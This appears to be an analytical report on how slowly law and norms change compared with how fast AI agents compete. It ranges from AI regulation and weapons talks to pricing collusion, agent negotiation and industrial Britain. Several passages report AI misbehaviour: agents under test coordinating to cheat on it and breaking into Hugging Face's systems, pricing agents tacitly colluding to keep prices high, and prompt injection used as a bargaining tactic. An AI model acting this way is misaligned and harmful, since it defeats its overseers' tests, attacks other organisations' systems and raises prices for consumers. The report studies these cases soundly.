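The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, came out in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for these models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. It banned a few uses from February 2025, and its main duties, which cover high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August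 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Many companies wanted the delay, which became law in July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from that month, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery. The EU took more than three years to pass the Act and about eight months to delay it, though changing dates is easier than writing a law.

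US federal courts require expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. That rule does not clearly apply when a party submits a program's output without an expert, for example through an employee who ran the program but does not know how it works. A committee of judges and lawyers chaired by Furman has been studying AI evidence for three years and has drafted a new Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standard as an expert's opinion (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

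The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). A trial lawyers' association feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage. The Justice Department, the only dissenter in the 2025 vote, sent a 13-page letter predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", as reported in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

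In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward and redrafted it for further study. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system works. At an October meeting, invited experts still struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software output, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

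Opposition explains only part of the delay. The same committee also published an amendment at that time on the use of a defendant's past convictions. Only one of the fifteen public comments on the amendment was critical, yet it is very unlikely to take effect before December 2027. After the committee, a rule still has to pass a standing committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*.

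There is also a case for waiting. The committee has discussed deepfakes at six meetings without publishing a rule, but only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. Existing rules deal with some other abuses. One federal judge in Virginia said in June 2026 that her court would issue no special orders on AI, and that lawyers who cite invented cases should expect sanctions anyway. The case for waiting is weaker for AI output offered as evidence without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and others told the committee that parties are already using such evidence, especially in criminal trials.

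### Autonomous weapons

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, have lasted longer and produced less. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. These states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, according to Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, after a report by a UN investigator of unlawful killings, and experts first met for four days in May 2014.

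A formal expert group followed. The UN disarmament office's (UNODA) *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* records 11 guiding principles in 2019 and no substantive report in 2021, although the group met for 20 days that year. The meetings it lists from 2017 to 2023 add up to 62 days, or about nine a year. Some states wanted fewer, and the group's 2019 meetings were cut from ten days to seven "at the insistence of Russia", according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The member states' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

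The group's latest task was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", in the words of Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. That wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript, and a review conference of all the members took up the question in Geneva in November.

That conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The members compromised on two more years of work. The expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The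 UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

Disagreement among states seems to be a bigger obstacle to agreement on AI weapons than slow diplomacy, although Brazil's ambassador remarked in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that "Diplomats are very slow." In October, 163 states backed negotiations in a UN committee vote, but several of the states that lead in developing these weapons want to avoid restrictions.

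| Case | Organised effort | Formal change | Effective compliance | Years to formal change | Years to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | 1787 | 1807 | about 1811 | 20 | 24 |
| Slavery in the British Caribbean | 1787 | 1833 | 1838 | 46 | 51 |
| Footbinding (Dingxian) | 1874 | 1902 | about 1919 | 28 | 45 |
| Chemical weapons | 1899 | 1993 | 2023, incomplete | 94 | 124 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 | 1996 to 2010 | 13 | 22 to 36 |
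| EU AI Act | 2021 | 2024 | 2028 at the earliest | 3 | 7 or more |
| US rule on AI evidence | 2023 | none yet | – | – | – |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | none yet | – | – | – |

Several of these dates are open to dispute. For example, a separate society against slavery itself began only in 1823, and counting from then gives 10 and 15 years instead of 46 and 51. The cases are also famous and mostly successful, and change would look much slower in a list of failed campaigns.

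It is therefore about right to say that contested rules take decades to change, but estimates of centuries come mainly from counting the years before anyone organised to change them. English ships had carried captives across the Atlantic since the 1560s, more than two hundred years before Clarkson and his colleagues met.

### What sets the pace

The time needed to gather evidence varies with the harm. Clarkson and Parliament took about four years to assemble a case against the slave trade that any sailor could have confirmed. Atmospheric scientists took eleven years to go from predicting ozone loss to measuring a hole in the ozone layer. The Congo reform campaign of the 1900s moved people with photographs, but when evidence is statistical or technical, the public has to trust somebody's interpretation of it, which makes it easier for opponents to dispute.

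Reformers need allies, including some who don't share their motives. DuPont had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs. In 1806 British abolitionists won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign and captured colonies by presenting it as a war measure against Britain's rivals, and Parliament abolished the British slave trade within a year.

A veto point is a stage at which one body or member can stop a proposal, and adding veto points slows change more than one might expect. If each of the 128 states in the weapons convention had an independent 99% chance of accepting a given text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Under a two-thirds rule, the same text would almost certainly pass. Real governments influence one another, so the calculation is only a guide, but it helps explain why members of the ozone treaty could tighten its limits several times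 while the weapons talks have not yet produced any limits.

Negotiators can get around a veto by moving talks elsewhere, but they can't make every state join the treaty or stay in it. The weapons convention also failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996. Canada moved the talks outside the convention, and about fourteen months later, in December 1997, more than 120 states signed a ban. Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving.

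Some change has to wait for older people to die, though probably less than people often suppose. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage among American adults rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015. If adult life lasts about 60 years, about 32% of adults were replaced in those 19 years. Turnover could account for nearly all of the 33-point rise only if almost everyone who died had been opposed and almost every new adult was in favour, and that was far from true. Dawn Baunach (2012) analysed surveys from 1988 to 2010 and attributed most of the change to people changing their minds. Footbinding was different because adults could not undo what their parents had done. The custom ended in Dingxian by 1919, but women there lived with bound feet for decades afterwards.

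Deliberate delay is hard to identify because it often looks like care. The Lords who asked to hear the evidence again in 1792 were following a respectable procedure. So are people who now call for more study of AI evidence, and many of them are no doubt sincere. Opponents of change can ask for more study with very little effort, and the side that wants change usually has to agree or appear reckless.

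### How norms tip

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how a new norm spreads among states in three stages. It emerges when committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of governments to adopt it. If enough governments do, the others join in a cascade because they care about their standing or want to belong. Finally, the norm becomes so familiar that officials follow it without debate. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point between the first two stages rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. The campaign to ban landmines fit this pattern well. About 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and twice as many signed the treaty that December.

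Autonomous weapons fit Finnemore and Sikkink's theory of norm cascades badly, since far more than a third of states already want a treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this by adding that some states are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Which states are critical depends on the issue. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because anyone can explain a failed cascade afterwards by saying a critical state held out.

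Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested tipping in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, group members met in pairs and each proposed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned a little money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group settled on one name, even though nobody could see what the whole group was doing. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, varying their number from group to group. Minorities below about a quarter of the group failed to change the convention. Minorities of about a quarter or more won over most or all of the others, and in one case a single extra confederate seems to have made the difference.

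A quarter of a group can get the other three quarters to adopt a new name. Suppose each ordinary player remembers the last twelve partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15% of the group are confederates using the new name, the chance that at least seven of the twelve used it is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% are, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes others more likely to switch, so a few lucky runs can start a cascade at 25% but hardly ever at 15%. The minority has to be larger when people remember more encounters, because they are harder to sway.

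The experiment's participants had no stake in either name, the confederates never wavered, and people were paired at random. Footbinding comes fairly close to these conditions, on Mackie's account, because parents mainly wanted to do what other families did. The slave trade was different because planters gained from slavery whatever their neighbours thought of it. The experiment is therefore evidence that norms can change quickly where people mostly want to coordinate, but it has little bearing on rules that take money or power from somebody.

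### Quick finishes and emergency laws

A critic of the second premise could say that changes which take a long time overall can still finish quickly. In Dingxian nearly all of the change came in the last twenty years, well within a generation. British abolitionists lost for almost two decades before the Commons passed their bill by 283 votes to 16. In the earlier arithmetic, spreading strategies also had a long, barely visible start. A reform that has hardly begun may therefore be much nearer to success than it looks.

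The objection is right that change can start slowly and then speed up. But the harm continues during the slow period. British ships carried tens of thousands of Africans across the Atlantic in a typical year between the Commons vote of 1792 and the ban on the slave trade. Reformers also can't tell in advance which slow starts will lead to rapid change.

Legislatures can pass laws within days or weeks in a crisis. During the bank runs of March 1933, the American Congress received an emergency banking bill, passed it and sent it to President Roosevelt in a single day. In New Zealand, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March 2019. Parliament voted 119 to 1 on 10 April, 26 days later, to ban most semi-automatic weapons. Owners had handed in about 56,000 prohibited firearms by the end of the year.

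Those laws had longer histories than the dates suggest. Treasury officials had worked on banking measures before Roosevelt took office, and an official review in New Zealand had recommended much tighter gun controls in 1997, 22 years before the massacre removed the opposition to them. Haste also causes mistakes. In July 2014 the British Parliament took four days to pass a law on the retention of phone and internet records, and the High Court found parts of it unlawful a year later.

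The second premise therefore holds for contested rules, but not where the harm is plain, a remedy is available and few powerful people oppose it. Emergency laws also depend on an event that everybody notices on the same day, and an agent that takes a cent from each of millions of transactions may never cause one.

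## How quickly AI agents compete

The third premise is that AI agents compete far faster than people do. "Faster" can mean that they act more often or that their strategies change more quickly. Researchers have measured both rates in pricing software, and have also measured how often bargaining agents act. An entire economy of such agents is still a projection.

### Pricing software

Economists usually study pricing software using the Bertrand model, in which sellers set prices and buyers decide whom to buy from. If two shops sell the same thing, the one that is a cent cheaper gets all the customers, so competition pushes the price down almost to cost. Both shops would earn more if they kept prices near what a monopolist would charge, but each could then gain by undercutting the other.

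Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would keep prices high when nobody had told them to. Their programs used a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of values, Q, which estimate how much profit each price will bring in the long run, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous period. After each sale it updates the entry for the price it has just used:

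new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next period)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. At first the program picks many prices at random, and later it nearly always picks the one with the highest value.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the profit the programs earned, πᴺ the profit under competition and πᴹ the profit under monopoly. Competition gives 0 and monopoly gives 1. The programs mostly scored between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then went back up over the next few periods. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is also how human cartels keep their members in line.

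But the programs learned very slowly. In a mid-range case they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or about 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour.

German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities, provided evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper published in a journal in 2024. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day and faster reactions to rivals. In the 2020 version, margins in places with exactly two stations rose by 28% if both appeared to have adopted the software and did not change if only one had. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent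 with programs that learn gradually.

Both studies are now dated because they concern programs that had to learn each market from scratch. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them into a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Two agents, each acting for one firm, set prices for 300 periods. In every period, each agent received its costs, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It was told to maximise long-run profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that their rival was a computer.

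Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly and sometimes pushed prices above what a monopolist would want. Those runs, from December 2023 and January 2024, used GPT-4, which is now long out of date. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results hold with GPT-5.2.

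The newest results are less uniform. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses the more competitive version of the model, in which the goods are identical and the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Language-model agents still kept prices high if they set one price every period and could see the full record of their rivals' prices. Agents that worked from summaries and set a range of prices for the next 25 periods, with a probability for each price, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

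Bichler and colleagues also measured how long older kinds of learning program take to reach competitive prices. The table converts the counts into calendar time.

| Pricing program | Where prices settled | Periods needed | At one price an hour | At one price a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | Well above competition | about 850,000 | 97 years | 19 months |
| Trial-and-error learners (Bichler and colleagues) | Mostly near competition | 600,000 (median) | 68 years | 14 months |
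| Learners that use rivals' prices (Bichler and colleagues) | Near competition | up to 10,000 | up to 14 months | up to 7 days |
| GPT-4 (Fish and colleagues) | Above competition | 250 or fewer | 10 days | 4 hours |

The experiments used different goods and different tests for whether prices had settled, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. Even so, the language model reached its price level thousands of times sooner than Q-learning did. It didn't have to act more often to do this, because it already had general knowledge of pricing. For regulators, this means high prices could appear within days of two shops installing new software, compared with about a year at the German stations.

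Some older programs also adapt quickly. Bichler and colleagues found that language models gained from adapting faster than ordinary learners, but lost most of this advantage against programs that could work out what every other price would have earned. Asking a language model for a new price at every sale is also expensive, which is one reason a firm might ask only every 25 periods.

### Cartel law without a cartel

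Cartel law mostly prohibits agreements between competitors. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and European law forbids anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices". A petrol station may lawfully watch the station across the road and match its prices. Allowing this usually does little harm because people find it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other, and when they talk they tend to leave evidence.

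The agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues had no agreement with each other, but they did write notes about their reasons, and many of the notes that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its next price. This led to substantially higher prices. Fear of retaliation therefore helped keep prices up, as it does in a cartel, although each agent had developed it separately.

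Regulating the instructions would be hard too, since neither set mentioned collusion and a difference of a few lines changed prices substantially. Bichler and colleagues add that an auditor who read the instructions and knew the model could still miss the cause, which may lie in how the firm gives the model past prices. American prosecutors have begun to say that ignorance is no excuse. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A columnist in Mint now worries that legal doctrine may apply too broadly, after worrying nine years earlier that the law could not address collusion between algorithms.

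Lawmakers have so far dealt with a simpler problem, in which competitors share a program and its input data. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, and tenants soon sued. The Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement under which the software could no longer use rivals' confidential data to set rents, and could be trained on that data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

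Some states had acted in the meantime. In October 2025, New York passed a law against rent-setting software that coordinates landlords, which took effect in December. California passed a law the same month that covers all industries and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, bans coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's price, and makes it easier to bring a case. Connecticut's ban on rent software that uses rivals' confidential data also took effect on 1 January 2026. RealPage sued to stop the New York law, arguing that it violated free speech.

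The proposed settlement came 37 months after ProPublica's report, and landlords had been using such software for years before that. This was quick compared with the reforms in the previous section, partly because the old law against agreements already covered much of the conduct. None of these measures clearly covers two shops whose separate agents arrive at high prices by watching each other. Even if both shops used the same language model and a California court counted that as a shared algorithm, a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

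Markets can also change during a case. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 for monopolising personal social networking and lost in November 2025. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, note that the judge stressed how much social media had changed since the suit began, and that many commentators blamed the slow pace of antitrust cases relative to product development. Meta's products are not AI agents in this report's sense, but if five years of change in apps can weaken a case, a case about a market where pricing strategies change within days will be harder to litigate.

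### Agents that bargain

Firms have used software to bargain for several years. In 2022 Walmart began using a program from the company Pactum to renegotiate contracts with suppliers too numerous for its human negotiators to handle individually, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Vaccaro and her colleagues held a tournament to see what happens when both sides use software. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents completed about 120,000 negotiations with one another over a chair, a lease and a job offer.

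Each agent took part in about 950 negotiations. If the tournament ran without a break for a week, the agents finished about 700 negotiations an hour. If it fitted into one twelve-hour night, they finished about 10,000 an hour. The researchers chose a small model, GPT-4o-mini, partly because it could finish its runs overnight. In a separate part of the study, 259 people had negotiated against the agents 1,550 times, or about six times each.

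The entrants had five days to test and rewrite their agents' instructions before the final round, during which the instructions stayed fixed. The agents bargained at machine speed, but their strategies changed only as fast as people could rewrite them. Old lessons about human bargaining also held up well. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals but got less out of each one. A new tactic was prompt injection, in which a message includes text that the other side's model may treat as an instruction.

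*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation by Microsoft researchers, suggests that competition among agents could reward speed. Up to 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers, choosing among up to 300 agents that represented restaurants or building contractors. Each shopping agent had to find the business that offered everything its customer wanted at the lowest price. The better models came close to the best possible outcome when search results were perfect, but did worse with ordinary search. Giving them more results to choose from lowered customers' gains further, by about 4% for one model and 65% for another.

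When offers came in one after another, the agents strongly favored the first, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues found that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from a faster computer than from better food, and once every restaurant had bought one, each would need a still faster one to get ahead. But the agents in this market didn't learn from one day to the next, and a customer who lost money by taking the first offer might tell the agent to wait for three. The study also used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may wait for more offers.

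Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) ran the experiment with real goods instead of a simulation. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees an agent each and $100 to spend. The agents bought and sold the employees' belongings for a week, and after a short initial interview nobody could intervene or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls, and the employees then met to hand them over.

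That is about one deal an hour if the trading was spread evenly over the week, far below the thousand actions an hour that would count as fast in most business. But the trial also showed how harm can go unnoticed at any speed. Anthropic secretly ran parallel versions of the market in which some employees had a weaker model. The average price was $24.18 when a strong model sold to a weak one, compared with $18.63 when both sides had the strong model. Yet people gave deals made by the two models almost the same fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Correction usually starts with a complaint, and people who thought their deals were fair had no reason to complain.

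Trials with a few agents may be a poor guide to busy markets. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which a program trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer matches once other agents competed for the same scarce demand. A version trained against rivals avoided that problem but failed because some of the numbers it received in use differed from those used in training. Firms that want to retrain their agents quickly will probably run into such failures, and their engineers may need longer to find the cause than to retrain the agent.

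### The Hugging Face incident

In the busiest recorded episode involving AI agents, the agents coordinated more than they competed in a market, so it is evidence only about speed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to cheat on the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Investigators counted 688 that joined the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack, says report*.

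Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The traffic averaged at least 417 messages and files an hour over those seven days. That is only about one every three hours from each of the 1,200 agents, a rate any office worker could match. This average understates how fast each agent worked, because the agents did much besides sending messages and some were active for only part of the week. Still, much of the speed came from the number of agents. Even if each had written no faster than a person, no person could have read the messages as they arrived. Greenblatt also reports that the agents had developed a general way to cheat within four hours, which is a better sign of how quickly a new strategy can appear.

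The official response took months. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, eight days after the period ended. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to keep its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). OpenAI and the independent investigators published reports in late August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

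The suit came 126 days after the end of the incident, which is fast for a case of this size. Bonta sued under existing law against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and he wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and impose penalties. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that it had strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At the July rate, the agents would have exchanged more than 1.2 million messages and files in those 126 days, so someone had to stop them before a court could act.

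### A whole economy of agents

In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh write that agents able to carry out long tasks with little supervision may spread through the economy within a decade. They devote much of the chapter to open questions, such as how agents will behave towards one another and what institutions their markets will need. A human trader has a name, an address and property that a court can seize, but an agent may have none of these unless somebody builds a system that connects it to a responsible person. Its owner can also copy or delete it at will.

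Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), ask how separate an economy of AI agents would be from the human one. People could design it with barriers that keep a crash among agents from spreading, or it could develop unplanned, with few barriers. They think the world is heading for the second kind, with agents trading at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee. They suggest building auctions, identity checks and other safeguards before that happens. Project Deal and the Microsoft simulation are both far too small to test their forecast.

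In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that courts answer questions about agents slowly and after the event, and that broad economic instability is likely unless states keep pace. They propose a register of agents and contracts that software would check before each act. They are promoting their own design, and their prediction of instability rests more on argument than measurement. The more modest point, that somebody must be able to tell whose agent did what, doesn't depend on their scheme.

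### The "normal technology" objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known argument against expecting any of this soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption. They expect adoption to take decades, however fast the software runs, because organisations change slowly. Firms have to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and work out who is liable when something goes wrong, and they are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners rebuilt the factories around them, which took about forty years.

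Adoption figures give them some support. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of AI agents somewhere, but no more than 10% said so for any single business function. These numbers have probably risen since. Adoption is further along in pricing than in most work. According to Fish and colleagues, the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and several airlines have adopted generative AI for pricing.

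The share of firms using AI doubled about every 17 months at the rate the Census Bureau reported. That is fast for a technology, but slow enough for a legislature to pass a law between doublings, and much slower than the case in which a harmful strategy doubles every day.

Slow adoption of AI agents is weak evidence that competition will stay slow once firms use them. A market can become fast after agents enter, as stock markets did when exchanges admitted trading programs. Two retailers might spend three years deciding whether to let a language model set their prices. After that, either can change how it competes by rewriting a few lines of instructions. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, a few lines were enough to move prices towards the monopoly level within 250 periods.

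So the third premise already holds in some markets, but not yet in most. Because agents are arriving slowly, lawmakers have a chance to write standing rules market by market, if they know which markets are about to admit agents. Often a private company decides whether to admit them. Batt and Dinçer report that in November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, for sending agents disguised as human shoppers into its store. Amazon can keep such agents out as long as the courts allow it and doing so serves its interests, but it could also admit them at any time by changing its terms, and sellers would then have to deal with them immediately.

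## Harm while law lagged: factories, workplace accidents and leaded petrol

The fourth premise of the argument from speed is that harm builds up where competition changes faster than its restraints, and that some of the harm lasts. Early British factories, American workplace accidents and leaded petrol all harmed people for decades before an effective rule arrived. These cases fit the premise, but slow institutions are only one possible cause of such delays. Ignorance of the harm, the lack of a remedy or opposition from people who profit can also cause them.

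### Wages in industrial Britain

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, who had worked at his family's manufacturing firm in Manchester, published *The Condition of the Working Class in England*. He described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average wage, adjusted for prices, rose by only 12%. If wages had kept pace with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840 than they were.

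The difference went mostly to the owners of capital. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. From 1840 to 1900 real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%, so workers as a class made up most of the earlier shortfall, though few of those who had worked through the pause in wage growth lived to see it.

Allen does not blame slow institutions. His explanation starts from a standard equation for how an economy builds up capital:

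Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + Iₜ − δKₜ₋₁

K is the stock of capital, such as mills and engines, I is the year's investment, and δ is the share of old capital that wears out. Allen assumes that investment depends on income from property, whereas economists usually assume that people invest a fixed share of national income. In his model, inventions raise the demand for capital faster than owners can supply it, so profits rise and wages stall. The owners reinvest their profits, and after some decades there is enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

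If this is right, a quicker Parliament could not easily have ended the pause, because taxing profits to raise wages would have cut the investment that later raised wages. Other economists give more weight to war, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and kept food expensive until 1846. Allen suspects that these were incidental. In any case, a Parliament of landowners passed the Corn Laws deliberately, so they are not an example of law lagging behind.

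Economists also dispute the figures. Gregory Clark thinks that real wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's sources suggest, which would make workers the winners of the industrial revolution. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. A weaver's wage might then buy much more cloth but hardly any more bread. On these figures, owners were not taking a steadily larger share of income, contrary to Engels's account.

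### Deaths in the growing towns

Wage figures do not measure the harm from smoke and sewage. Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, estimated that life expectancy at birth in the largest British towns outside London was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, compared with about 40 in the country as a whole. The figures were this low mainly because so many small children died. Szreter blamed local politics, arguing that small employers and workers no longer acted together and that ratepayers in the new industrial towns would not pay for water, drains and decent housing.

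The evidence for the 1830s is thin. It comes entirely from Glasgow's burial records, and the estimate for the 1840s comes from Liverpool and Manchester, according to *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020). Davenport also found that deaths among children aged one to four had risen in the countryside. Between 1825 and 1837, in the remote farming parish of Morchard Bishop in Devon, 48 in every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth. In the surrounding farming district, the figure for 1838 to 1844 was 86. The comparison is imperfect because the district was much larger than the parish, but both were thinly populated. Child mortality also stayed high until about 1870 in many places, so the 1830s and 1840s do not stand out as uniquely bad.

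Davenport thinks scarlet fever became more deadly during these decades in both town and country. In *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2020), Szreter and Mooney replied that the disease had no significant recorded impact until the 1840s, a decade too late to explain the trend. They still attribute the later improvement to public health measures that towns began in earnest in the late 1860s. Davenport answered in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends* (2021) with new evidence that scarlet fever was already a major killer by the late 1830s. She also applied their method and still found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy.

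Nobody in 1840 could prevent or cure scarlet fever, so deaths from it were not the fault of a slow Parliament or a stingy town council. Deaths from filthy water were preventable, because engineers could build sewers and reservoirs well before anyone understood germs. Even so, the towns are poor evidence that rapid change itself does the damage. British towns also grew very fast between about 1760 and 1820, and their death rates fell, partly because of inoculation and vaccination against smallpox. Campop, a Cambridge research group on population history, reports that rapid growth before 1820 did not necessarily shorten lives.

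Coal smoke is a better example of harm that the law was slow to address. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, cite an estimate that coal explains about a third of the gap between urban and rural death rates in nineteenth-century Britain. Parliament did little about smoke from household fires until 1956, four years after a London smog killed thousands of people. The smoke had been visible for generations, but coal was the cheapest way to keep warm, and the people who breathed the smoke also produced it.

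### The Factory Acts

In 1784 doctors investigated an outbreak of fever at a cotton mill near Manchester and warned against long hours and night work for children. One of the mill's owners, Sir Robert Peel, later entered Parliament, and in 1802 he brought in the first Factory Act. It covered apprentices, mostly orphans and paupers whom parishes had sent to the mills. It limited them to twelve hours' work a day, banned night work and required some schooling. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint two unpaid visitors, a magistrate and a clergyman, to enforce it.

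Many magistrates never enforced the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802, and it soon failed to cover many of the children working in mills. Early mills stood beside remote streams and needed apprentices because few families lived nearby. Steam engines allowed owners to build in towns, where they could hire children who lived with their parents. The Act did not limit those children's hours because they were not apprentices.

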